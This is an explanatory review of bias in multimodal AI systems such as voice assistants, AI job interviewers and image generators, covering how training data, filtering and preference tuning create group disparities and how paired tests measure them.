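# Bias in multimodal AI models used for social interaction: sources, effects, audits and remedies

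## Which models these are and what counts as bias

Bias in multimodal AI models is a systematic difference in how well the models work for different groups of people, or in how they treat or depict them. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of signal, such as text, sound and images. A chatbot that receives only typed words has few clues about who is typing, perhaps a name or a turn of phrase. A model that processes a voice or a camera picture constantly receives identity cues, whether or not the task requires them. An identity cue is anything in a voice, face or name that lets others guess a person's gender, race, age or origin.

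People now meet such models in conversation. The most familiar are voice assistants. Amazon made its assistant Alexa Plus free to all Fire TV users in the United States in August 2026 (Rao, 2026, *Amazon is upgrading Alexa Plus with new features*), and in October it announced five more home devices that run the latest Alexa (Amazon, 2026). Other companies make systems with a face or a role. HeyGen offers lifelike on-screen avatars that can hold a live conversation. In January 2025, Krafton and Nvidia presented PUBG Ally, a computer-controlled teammate that talks with the player during a shooting game. The start-up Alex makes a system that conducts first-round job interviews by voice, and Engineered Arts builds Ameca, a humanoid robot with a mobile face. Laban, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Fairness in Conversational User Interfaces*, treat chatbots, virtual agents and social robots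 as one class. They point out that somebody has to choose an embodied system's skin tone, voice and body movement, and that these choices reflect assumptions about what an assistant or a teacher should look like.

### How sound and pictures reach the language model

Nearly all of these systems use a transformer, a type of neural network that works on vectors, or lists of numbers. Software must therefore first convert everything a user provides into vectors. Text is simple to convert. The software splits it into short pieces called tokens and looks up a vector for each one.

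Turning sound into vectors takes more work. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the steps for a current model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Software samples the sound 16,000 times a second and computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. A network called an encoder then compresses the columns into vectors that each cover about 160 milliseconds, so ten seconds of speech become about 62 vectors. Because the vectors describe the sound itself, they may hold traces of pitch, breath and accent along with the syllables.

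An image encoder similarly divides a picture into squares. The Qwen report lists SigLIP 2 as the vision encoder. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *SigLIP 2* that the encoder splits a picture 256 pixels wide and high into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. Each patch becomes one vector, so the picture becomes 256 vectors, and a face may spread over dozens of them.

The model then places the vectors for words, sounds and patches in a single sequence and relates them to one another through a mechanism called attention. It computes three new vectors from each one: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at one position against the keys at the others, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The model repeats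 this over many layers, then predicts the next word of its reply.

Suppose an applicant tells an AI interviewer that she spent two years in insurance claims. When the model computes its next question, it may give much of the weight to the vectors for "insurance claims" and some to vectors that carry a rolled r or a high pitch. The arithmetic doesn't separate what a person said from who said it, so only training can make the network give no weight to who is speaking.

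In Qwen3.5-Omni, a part called the Thinker composes the text of a reply and a part called the Talker produces the speech. The Talker receives the finished text along with the Thinker's vectors for the user's sounds and pictures, and it adjusts loudness, emotion and intonation to the conversation. So a user's voice can also change the tone of a reply, even when the wording stays the same.

### Transcribing first, or processing the sound directly

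Some systems that accept speech use an older design, a pipeline of separate programs in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a language model reads it and writes an answer, and a synthesiser speaks the answer. Only text passes between the programs, so emotion, intonation and speaking rate cannot influence the language model, as *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue systems, observes. Most of the accent is lost too, but indirect traces remain in the transcript as dialect words and as the recogniser's mistakes, which a strong accent can make more frequent.

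For *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, the developers built a simple pipeline from freely available parts. Overall, the pipeline did about as well as GLM-4-Voice and MiniCPM, two models that process speech directly, but it did worse on tasks where the manner of speaking matters. Pipelines are still common. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 176 publications on systems that use a language model to interpret human behaviour and found that most reduce sound and video to text before any reasoning starts.

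An audio language model processes the sound of speech without first turning it into a transcript. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. An encoder turns the sound into vectors, a small network called a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model, here called the decoder, writes the answer. A voice can reveal a speaker's age, gender, accent and emotional state, and in this design all of that information can reach the decoder.

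The decoder may not use the information about speaking style that the encoder retains. Koduru and colleagues recorded the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the style from the vectors inside each of four models. Near the end of the encoder, the classifier named the right style 82 to 85% of the time, against 14% for guessing. When asked to describe the speaker's tone, the three models that can answer questions were right only 20 to 54% of the time. Qwen2-Audio recognised about 1% of the whispers and Qwen2.5-Omni 94%. Chroma labelled the sentence "Go to hell!" angry in all seven styles, including laughing. The researchers attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's lead to its training to produce speech as well as text.

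The experiment tested speaking style but not accent or speaker identity, so it bears on identity cues only by analogy. In Qwen2-Audio, the style could be read from every layer of the decoder, but the model's answers hardly mentioned it. This suggests that asking a model which accent a speaker has is a poor way to learn whether the accent affects its replies.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared the two designs. It matched each of three audio language models with a pipeline that combined a speech recogniser and the same underlying language model, so that any difference in the answers would come from the handling of sound. One of the three, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its pipeline. When sorting news stories by topic, the two agreed at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96% of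 the time. Qwen2-Audio differed from its pipeline much more often, with agreement as low as 0.54 in judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

Billa also gives a measure of what the sound adds, the acoustic surplus I(A;Y) − I(T;Y). Here A is the audio, T is the transcript, Y is the correct answer to the task, and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Detecting sarcasm has a large surplus. Scoring the content of an interview answer should have a surplus near zero, because the transcript contains all the words. If a model that scores interview content gives different scores to two voices speaking the same words, the difference comes from something irrelevant to the task or from a failure to recognize the words.

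Both studies used models older than Qwen3.5-Omni, and newer ones may use more information from the voice. It is safest not to infer how much information about a speaker's identity reaches a model from the label "audio language model" or the product's age.

### Matching pictures with captions, and making pictures

Many models that process images learn to interpret them from captions on the web. This method became standard with CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each produces a single vector. For each batch of N pairs, training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of the N true pairs point in similar directions and those of the N² − N false pairs do not. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which gives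 more than a billion possible combinations. The trained model can classify a picture by finding the candidate description whose vector is nearest to the picture's. SigLIP 2, a successor trained on a collection of 10 billion images, classifies each combination separately as a match or a mismatch. Encoders of this family now supply the image vectors for vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. These encoders learn to place a certain kind of face near the words that tend to appear with such faces on the web.

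An image generator works in the other direction, from a description to a picture. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) divides it into a text encoder, a denoising network, and a converter between pixels and a compressed form of the picture called a latent. In training, the network receives x_σ = (1 − σ)x₀ + σε, a mixture of a real picture's latent x₀ and random noise ε, where σ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (only noise). It learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from picture to noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with fresh noise and moves step by step against the predicted direction until σ reaches 0. The description guides each step through attention. Qwen-Image-2.0, a current model, takes 40 steps, or 4 in a faster version (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026). *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann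 and colleagues, 2021) established the practice of denoising latents instead of pixels, with a slightly different training target, and the generator Stable Diffusion grew out of that work.

Because the noise differs each time, one description yields many different pictures. "A judge at work" doesn't specify the judge's sex, age or skin colour, so the generator fills these in for each picture. A pattern can therefore be seen only across many pictures, for example if ninety-five out of a hundred from the same description show men. The generator may not be the only source of that pattern, since commercial systems usually have a language model rewrite the description first, as Abdulrahman and colleagues note. The developers of Qwen-Image-2.0 removed details from full descriptions and trained their rewriter to add such details back. If a rewriter turns "a judge" into "a grey-haired man in a black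 robe", it has set the judge's sex and suggested his age before the generator starts.

### Three kinds of harm in one job interview

In this example, the applicant with two years in insurance claims speaks English with a Nigerian accent. She applies to a call centre, where an AI interviewer with a voice and an animated face conducts the first round.

The interviewer may fail to understand her speech. It records "claims" as "planes", asks her to repeat herself four times, and runs out of time before the last question, while applicants with a local accent finish with time to spare. This is a service gap, a difference between groups in how well a system works for them, and it exists even if she gets the job.

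She may also lose the job because the system misheard her, or because it scored her below a rival who gave equally good answers, even if it transcribed her perfectly. This is an allocative harm, meaning that a group receives fewer opportunities or resources, such as jobs or pay.

Representational harm occurs when a system depicts or describes a group in a demeaning, stereotyped or incomplete way. The interviewer might compliment her on her English even though it is her first language. Its written summary might call her "warm" where it would have called a man with the same answers "decisive". The animated faces the company offers for its interviewers might include none that look like her. All of this can happen even if she is hired, which is one reason a count of hiring decisions misses it.

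These harms often overlap, and some are hard to see in any single exchange. Laban and colleagues give the example of a system that routinely offers more clarification to one type of user than to another, though each reply looks harmless on its own. They add that people may feel dismissed by a system even when its responses to different groups are equivalent.

### Two meanings of "bias" and two of "fair"

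Researchers use the word bias for two findings that require different evidence. One is unequal performance. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2024) defines bias as a systematic error that makes a measurement less accurate for one group than for another. To find it, researchers need correct answers to compare with the model's output, such as a verified transcript of what each applicant said to compare with the speech recogniser's version.

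The other finding is that outputs shift with a person's identity even when the request is the same. Testing for this doesn't require a correct answer. A tester can have two voices read out identical answers and compare the scores, the follow-up questions and the tone of the replies. This is a paired test, which changes only the identity cue. People disagree about whether every shift it detects is bias.

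A system can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat people who give the same answers differently. Suppose an AI interviewer assesses 100 men and 100 women, each man paired with a woman who gave the same answers, and half of each group is qualified. It passes all 50 qualified men and 10 unqualified men, but only 40 qualified women and no unqualified women. Its decisions are right for 90 of the men and 90 of the women, so a comparison of accuracy finds no gap. Yet it passes 60 men and only 40 women, and in 20 of the pairs the man and the woman receive different results.

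The opposite case arises easily in a pipeline. The language model may give identical transcripts the same score whatever name is at the top, so a paired test on typed answers would find no problem. But the speech recogniser that produces the transcripts may garble one accent twice as often as another.

"Fair" is just as ambiguous, above all for image generators. Adewumi and colleagues count a generator as fair with regard to gender if it produces men and women with equal probability. Others want the pictures to match society. If women hold 30% of the software jobs in a country and a generator shows 40 women in 100 pictures of software developers, that is ten too few by the first standard and ten too many by the second. Measurement can't determine which standard is right. Equal shares are easier to test because the tester doesn't need to look anything up, but for race someone must first decide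 which groups should have equal shares. Matching society requires choosing which society to match, and a generator may have users in sixty countries with different workforces. A generator that accurately matches one of those workforces also reproduces the effects of whatever kept women out of those jobs.

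## How bias enters through data and training

Image generators, vision-language models and audio language models learn from material that people chose to collect. Developers then filter it, train a model on what is left, tune the model to suit human raters and sometimes add material that another model generated. Any of these stages can widen or narrow a difference between groups. Researchers have measured this best for gender in web images, and there is much less evidence for race, voices and face-to-face behaviour.

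### Collecting pictures from the web

A picture on the web usually comes with a short caption at best, and no record of the gender or race of the people in it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) adds these labels to LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million pictures with mainly English captions. The pictures and captions come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and researchers have trained open versions of CLIP on them.

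The audit first used an object detector, a program that finds things in pictures, to draw 276,824,258 boxes around people. When a person checked 200 of the pictures, 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box. The researchers then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable at that size. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million pictures.

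Three vision-language models labeled the gender in a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had labeled the same way, and used them to train a faster classifier to label the rest. The classifier gave the expected label for 97% of the boxes held back for testing, and for 90 to 95% of the people in two other datasets with human labels.

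Labelling race took an extra step, in which the researchers searched the captions for words linked to seven groups, such as country names, so that the sample would contain enough people from each. The same three models then labelled 7 million of these boxes, and the researchers trained a second classifier on the cases where all three agreed. It matched 87% of the test labels.

Two people then labelled 648 pictures by hand. They and the classifier never disagreed about whether someone was male or female, only about whether a picture was too unclear or too mixed to say. On race, the two people's agreement with each other was 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their average agreement with the classifier was 0.638. The classifier therefore agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but they agreed only moderately, and they differed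 most over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern. The audit's racial categories describe how people appear to a viewer, and its findings on race are less certain than those on gender.

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show people who look White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people, and in more than half, race is unclear. The captions name China more often than any other country, but fewer than a quarter of the pictures whose captions mention China contain a person, compared with 36% for the United States.

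Girrbach and colleagues next compared each group's share of crime-related pictures with its share of the whole collection. They counted a picture as crime-related if its caption contained any of 63 words such as "thief", "arrest" or "fraud". Men's share of these pictures was 57% higher than their share of the collection, and Black people's was 51% higher. The share of people who look Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times as large. White and East Asian people's shares were each 22% lower.

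These figures measure how often words and faces occur together. A caption containing "arrest" may belong to a photograph of a police officer, a lawyer or a victim, so the audit doesn't show that the captions call these people criminals. But CLIP learns to match every picture with its caption, so it may learn to associate these people with crime even from captions that don't describe them as criminals.

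A word-based scoring tool showed a similar pattern in the captions' tone. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33% were negative for pictures of men, 21% for pictures of women and 40% for pictures of people who look Middle Eastern. The lower figure for women is misleading, because a separate hate-speech detector gave higher scores to captions for pictures of women, and much of what it flagged was sexual content.

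### Recording voices and conversations

Collections of recorded speech overrepresent prestigious varieties of a language, such as General American English. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) trace part of this imbalance to a belief that some varieties are correct and others improper. Speech recognisers often make more errors with less prestigious varieties, such as African American English.

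A speech collection could contain equal hours from every group and still prepare a system better for some of them, because recording conditions and ways of speaking also matter. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's. If a system is trained on people reading aloud, spontaneous speech and speech affected by a medical condition will also differ from its training data.

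The labels attached to recordings also limit which errors a developer can notice later. Suppose a dataset labels speakers as "native" or "non-native". A call-centre applicant with a Nigerian accent speaks English as her first language, so "non-native" would be false, but "native" groups her with speakers of General American. If the recogniser fails on her accent, the group's average error rate will hide the failure because the recogniser transcribes most of the group accurately. Emotion labels are subjective, so a listener may mistake an unfamiliar intonation for anger, and a model trained on that listener's labels will learn the same mistake.

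To trace a recogniser's errors back to such choices, a researcher would need to know how many hours of each accent it was trained on. The LAION audit provides the equivalent figures for pictures of men and women. Even when the labels exist, speech is harder to correct than text. Deleting "she" from a text is simple, but an editor cannot remove a speaker's accent from a recording without altering the words, because both are part of the same sound.

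On-screen avatars and robots also need examples of how people behave while listening. In *Learning to Generate Context-Sensitive Backchannel Smiles for Embodied AI Agents*, Bilalpur, Inan and colleagues (2024) built a system that smiles at suitable moments, with mental health conversations in mind. Recordings of therapy are confidential, so they used 692 filmed conversations from YouTube in which pairs of people ask each other intimate questions. The speakers were willing to discuss illness and family on camera, which makes them unusual.

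The researchers marked 191 smiles in 48 of the conversations and kept 157 for analysis. A woman was listening to a woman in 72 of these, and a man was listening to a man in only 14. They judged each person's sex from the video and discarded videos where they couldn't tell, so the data leaves out people whose appearance is ambiguous.

The speaker's sex predicted how broad the listener's smile was, so the researchers made it one of the inputs to the smile generator. An avatar built this way may smile differently at a man and a woman who say the same thing. The paper doesn't establish which of them would get the broader smile. In one analysis, listeners smiled more weakly at men, a marginally significant difference, but in another their smiles were significantly narrower in response to women. With so few smiles, a handful of pairs could account for either result.

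### Filtering by CLIP score

Many captions on the web have little to do with their pictures. From about 2021, the makers of large collections used CLIP itself to remove such pairs. They discarded a pair if the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the caption fell below a threshold, which was 0.3 for LAION-400M. The audit of LAION-400M therefore describes a filtered sample of the web.

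Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated the procedure on 12.8 million pairs from another collection, CommonPool, and kept the 30% with the highest scores, as its makers had done. They ran a sample through Amazon's face analysis software and examined about 11,000 pictures that contained a single face. Filtering raised the number of pictures of men for every 100 of women from 142 to 164. Labelling gender with CLIP's own vectors instead gave a smaller rise, from 126 to 139.

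The filter passed pictures more often when they showed the gender that already had more pictures, which was girls among people who looked younger than 20 and men among older people. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that a group that starts with few pictures loses a larger share of them.

CLIP filtering was also more likely to drop captions in less common languages. English captions passed 48% of the time, which is unsurprising because CLIP learned from English text. Captions that mention gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than those that mention other identities, and content from non-Western web addresses passed less often than content from Western ones.

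Race fits the pattern less well. Pictures labelled Asian were the most likely to be dropped, followed by White and then Latino, and those labelled Black were the least likely, although White faces were by far the most numerous. The labels came from comparing CLIP's vector for each face with its vectors for people whose race was known, so they reflect how CLIP groups faces.

The filter changed who was in the collection, since the threshold alone decided what stayed. It is less clear why one group scored lower. CLIP may be worse at matching some people with their descriptions, or some websites may write poorer captions, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The exact pass rates apply only to one model and one threshold, but LAION-5B, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, was filtered in much the same way.

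### From the dataset to the model

An imbalance in the data matters only if the model learns it. Girrbach and colleagues tested whether this happens for gender, using a linear regression in which each data point is a word for a kind of person, such as "sailor", "client" or "homeowner". They used 2,261 words from one list and 356 from another.

The horizontal axis shows the bias in the data. For each word, the researchers found the captions in LAION-400M that contain it, kept those whose pictures show only women or only men, and worked out how strongly the word leaned towards one or the other. The vertical axis shows the bias in the model. For Stable Diffusion, this was the share of women among the pictures it generated from "A picture of a sailor" and so on, usually 100 pictures per word. For CLIP, it was

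d(c) = (mean similarity of c to pictures of women − mean similarity of c to pictures of men) / standard deviation of all these similarities,

where c is the word and similarity is again the cosine between two vectors.

They then drew the best straight line through the points. The headline result, that the data predicts 60 to 70% of the gender bias, is the R² of that line:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

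Here y is the model's bias for a word, ŷ is the value on the line and ȳ is the average over all words. An R² of 0.64 means the line accounts for 64% of the variation in bias between words. R² was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. For CLIP it ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which pictures of men and women the researchers used to test it, and was highest with pictures from LAION-400M itself.

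R² measures only how well the data's bias predicts which words lean further towards men or women than others, so this result doesn't mean that balancing the data would remove 60 to 70% of the bias. If a generator showed exactly 20 percentage points fewer women than its training data for every word, all the points would lie on a straight line and R² would be 1, even though the generator had shifted every word towards men. Something like this may happen in Stable Diffusion, since the researchers found many words that go mainly with women in the data but produce mainly men in its pictures.

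The correlation also does not prove causation. Nobody retrained a model with a different share of women for "sailor" to see whether its pictures changed. A model may learn about "sailor" partly from words that occur with it, such as "captain" and "beard", so the direct count may be a proxy for other features of the text. Shared labelling errors could also raise the correlation. One of the three models that supplied the dataset's gender labels also classified the people in Stable Diffusion's pictures, and if it tends to label people with short hair as men, it will do so in both sets of images. Stable Diffusion was also trained on parts of LAION-5B, whose gender balance the researchers assumed to be similar to that of the labelled dataset.

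Still, a correlation of about 0.8 over more than two thousand words is hard to explain if the data played no part, and the result held across 12 versions of CLIP. Girrbach and colleagues call their results for race inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White. Researchers have therefore measured the link between crime words and race in the data well, but have not established whether these models learn it. Training pairs of models on data that differs only in its balance would test both the causal claim and rebalancing as a remedy.

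Some of the remaining variation may come from the model. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) compared two image generators trained on the same photographs of celebrities, one with four encoding blocks and one with six. In one example, starting from the same noise, the shallower model drew a blond man and the deeper one drew a man with dark hair. Blond men make up 0.86% of the photographs and other men 40.81%. The example was selected, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows how a design decision can push a picture towards the majority. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that changing the settings used to generate pictures can also alter a finished model's bias without retraining.

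Training on a larger collection does not necessarily reduce such problems. Girrbach and colleagues review two studies that compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with models trained on its successor of 2 billion pairs. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) found that the larger collection doubled the models' gender skew and increased their racial skew. Birhane and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on photographs of faces and found that, with more data, the models were less likely to label people as animals. But some large models became 65% more likely to label Black men as criminals and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way, while some smaller models became less likely to do so.

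More data doesn't guarantee less bias, but these comparisons can't show that size itself was to blame. Hong and colleagues note that the English part of the larger collection also used a lower CLIP threshold, 0.28 instead of 0.3, so the collections differ in content as well as size. Al Sahili and colleagues concluded that composition matters more than scale. They also found that OpenAI's original CLIP, trained on a different set of 400 million pairs, had less gender bias but more racial bias than a model of the same size trained on LAION-400M.

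### Tuning on human preferences

After the main training, developers often tune a generator to make pictures that people like. They show raters several pictures made from one description and ask which is best. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each picture a score r. A common method sets the probability that raters prefer picture A to picture B at 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Developers then adjust the generator so that its pictures score higher. If raters' choices depend on who is in the picture, the scores will too.

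Raters' choices depend on attractiveness, at least for faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, which should be equally realistic, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive as the better picture. This effect was weaker when the instructions asked only about image quality than when they asked about aesthetic preference, but it was still present.

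The same researchers then edited 100 portraits one feature at a time, such as hair colour or face width, and scored the 16,000 results with five reward models trained on human choices. In four of the five, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score (0.49 to 0.68). The exception was ImageReward, whose raters' instructions stressed fidelity to the description. Of the other four, two also gave markedly higher scores to younger faces, and three gave lower scores to chubbier ones. Generators tuned on such scores shifted towards younger and more feminine faces, sometimes even when the description asked for an unattractive one. A company may therefore struggle to generate an avatar of a plain, middle-aged interviewer.

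Preference tuning can shift a model's output towards men or towards women. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu et al., 2025) examined two public collections of raters' choices between pictures. Where one picture showed a man and the other a woman, raters in HPDv2 favoured men for 18 of 26 activities, such as cooking or running, while raters in Pick-a-Pic favoured women for 11 of 18. The researchers then tuned one video generator separately with different reward models and asked each version for videos of a "person" from one of seven ethnic groups doing one of 42 activities. The table gives the share of videos that showed a man, along with each reward model's own leaning, measured as the gap between its average standardised scores for pictures of men and of women.

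| Reward model used for tuning | Leaning towards men (+) or women (−) | Videos showing a man |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1, trained on unreleased data | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows provide the best causal evidence for any stage of training. Cai and colleagues built both reward models from the same 2.94 million pairs of pictures. Each pair matched a picture of a man with one of a woman from the same ethnic group doing the same thing, and the two models differed only in which picture counted as preferred. The difference in the videos must therefore come from that reversal. The size of the effect is harder to predict. HPSv2.1 favours women only slightly, yet it reduced the share of men more than the reward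 model built to prefer women.

Generating more pictures of women doesn't mean portraying them better. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the reward model PickScore to improve generated pictures of people, and the share with sexual content rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. They kept the generator's weights fixed and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the score, a method that shows which changes a reward model favours.

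They also found a strong effect on race. They searched for starting noise that would produce, for instance, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", and then adjusted the noise to raise a reward model's score. With ImageReward, 76% of the people who had not looked White at the start looked White at the end, and with HPS, 89% did. Some of this shift could be the generator returning to its usual output once the chosen noise changed. But when the researchers adjusted the noise to lower the score, far more people kept their original appearance, so the reward models must account for part of the shift.

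It is unclear how far this carries over to tuned generators. When Cai and colleagues scored pictures of everyday activities with two versions of HPS, neither version preferred White people. Their results for the tuned video generators don't settle the question, because the reported ethnicity scores don't match their definition. Each score is defined as a group's share of the videos minus one seventh, so it can't fall below about −0.14, but the paper reports values as low as −0.43.

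All three studies concern pictures and video. Assistants that answer spoken questions also go through tuning, and their raters may prefer a certain tone towards certain speakers. To find out, researchers would need to compare an assistant's replies before and after tuning, using the same words spoken in different voices.

### Training on generated data

Developers may add generated pictures to training data deliberately to improve a model, or collect them by accident with other material from the web, as *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes. If a generator slightly exaggerates an imbalance, a model trained on its pictures could learn the exaggerated version and exaggerate it further.

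Suppose women appear in 30% of the photographs of some occupation, and a generator always shows them four-fifths as often as its training data does. If each new model is trained only on the previous model's pictures, the share of women in the training data falls from 30% to 24%, then to 19%, then to 15%, and continues towards zero. If half of the data in each round is instead fresh photographs, the share falls to 27% in the next round and levels off at 25%. The bias still grows, but only up to a limit that depends on how much real data is added each round.

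Actual generators err in more complicated ways, though the theoretical work studies the same kind of mixture. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* examines the long-run result of such a process and shows that truncation error alone is enough to move the model steadily away from the real data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that repeated training may lose the tails of a distribution, meaning its rare cases. In a collection of faces, those could be people from small minorities or people in jobs where their gender is unusual. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes another failure, in which image generators make new pictures at first but after several rounds mostly copy the ones they were trained on. None of the three papers measures gender or race, so their relevance to bias is an inference.

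*Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) replaced between 20% and 100% of about 2.8 million captioned pictures with images Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions, then trained CLIP models on the results. The models' ability to find the right picture for a caption stayed about the same at every level of replacement. A developer who checked only that ability would not notice that generated people had replaced those in the original training pictures. The experiment covered only one round of replacement and training, so it can't show whether bias builds up over several.

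Some experiments have repeated the loop with text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) started with 27,752 human-written biographies, balanced so that any later skew would come from the training itself. It then trained language models on biographies generated by earlier models and reported that gender bias grew. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) followed a small Google model, Gemma-2-2b-it, through three rounds of generated text and found that different measures of bias diverged. It treats both growth and levelling off as possible outcomes.

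None of these experiments settles whether the loop increases bias in pictures of people. A convincing experiment would run for several rounds, count gender and apparent race after each, and vary the amount of fresh data. It would also need to include the selection developers apply between rounds. If they keep only the generated pictures with the highest reward scores, and the reward model scores White or attractive faces higher, the next model trains on a more uniform set of faces even if the generator added no bias.

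## How bias is measured

Most researchers use some form of paired test to find out how a finished model will treat people, because they can't tell from the training data alone. Every step of such a test involves choices, and a poor choice can create a false difference or hide a real one.

### Running a paired test

To test whether a voice assistant writes different stories for women and men, a tester first chooses the groups to compare and finds speakers from each, then matches the content so that both groups say the same things. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) did this in *VIBE* with a public collection of recordings in which 48 male and 43 female actors speak the same 12 sentences. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) paired every man's recording with a woman's that had the same words and accent and a similar length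 and age range.

A tester who doesn't match the questions asked by each group can find bias in a model that has none. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, 2026) shows this with a simulation. Female voices asked 800 hard questions and 200 easy ones, and male voices asked 200 hard ones and 800 easy ones. Liu drew the scores for the answers from distributions that depended only on difficulty, averaging 5 for hard questions and 6 for easy ones. A plain comparison put the scores for answers to male voices 12% above those for female voices, well outside the margin of error. The gap fell to 0.3% or less once the analysis took account of each question's meaning, represented by vectors from the audio language model itself. This correction is useful for recordings of real conversations, where speakers choose their own words.

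Once the recordings match, the tester sends each one to the model with the same instruction, such as a request for a short story about an imaginary person. A second language model extracts attributes from each reply, for example the character's job, education and personality. It should receive only the text, because it could otherwise react to the voice. The tester counts how often each attribute occurs in each group and calculates a score for the difference.

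Chance alone will produce some difference, so the last step is a significance test. The tester shuffles the labels "female" and "male" at random, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. If only 1% of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The shuffling has to keep each speaker's recordings together, because recordings of the same person aren't independent. Each actor in the collection that Lin and colleagues used supplied about 80 clips. If something in one woman's voice leads the model to write about nurses, shuffling single recordings treats the stories it writes from her clips as separate pieces of evidence. It also scatters those stories across both groups, which makes the shuffled scores too low, so a peculiarity of one voice looks like gender bias.

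The number of speakers therefore limits what a test can establish. With two women and two men, there are only six ways to assign the labels, and swapping the two groups leaves the score unchanged, so at least a third of the shuffles will match the real result, however many sentences each person records. Liu found that individual speakers can matter a lot in LibriSpeech, a standard collection of people reading aloud. When transcribing one part, with 40 speakers, Qwen2-Audio had a 28% lower error rate for men than for women. In another part, with 33 speakers, its error rate was 16% higher for men. Much of the apparent gap disappeared when the analysis allowed for differences between individual speakers.

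Testing many models at once also makes it more likely that some will appear biased by chance. Lin and colleagues reported 120 comparisons, about six of which would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if no model had any bias. They therefore applied a correction that limits the share of false findings.

### Turning replies into a score

Total variation distance measures how far the groups' replies differ. Let |G| be the number of groups, P_g(v) the share of group g's replies that have the value v, such as "nurse", and P̄(v) the average of those shares over all groups. Then

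TVD = (1/|G|) Σ_g ½ Σ_v |P_g(v) − P̄(v)|

Score = 100 × TVD / (1 − 1/|G|)

The second line rescales the result so that it runs from 0 to 100, whatever the number of groups.

Suppose stories for female voices feature nurses 60% of the time and mechanics 40%, while stories for male voices feature nurses 20% of the time and mechanics 80%. The averages are 40% nurses and 60% mechanics. Each group differs from the average by 0.2 for each occupation, and half the sum of these differences is 0.2. The average over the two groups is also 0.2, and dividing it by 1 − ½ gives 0.4, a score of 40.

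With two groups, the score and the percentage that the distributions share add up to 100. In the example, both groups have at least 20% nurses and at least 40% mechanics, so they share 60%. The highest score in *VIBE* is 46, which leaves 54% shared, although the paper says that one group's distribution "barely overlaps" with the other's. A score of 46 is still a large difference when only the voice changes.

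The score doesn't show the direction of a difference, so it would also be 40 if male voices got the nurses instead. It also doesn't account for how similar two values are, so a model that suggests "baking" to women and "baking bread" to men could score 100. Testers can reduce this problem by merging near-duplicates and dropping rare values, but the score then depends partly on how they do so.

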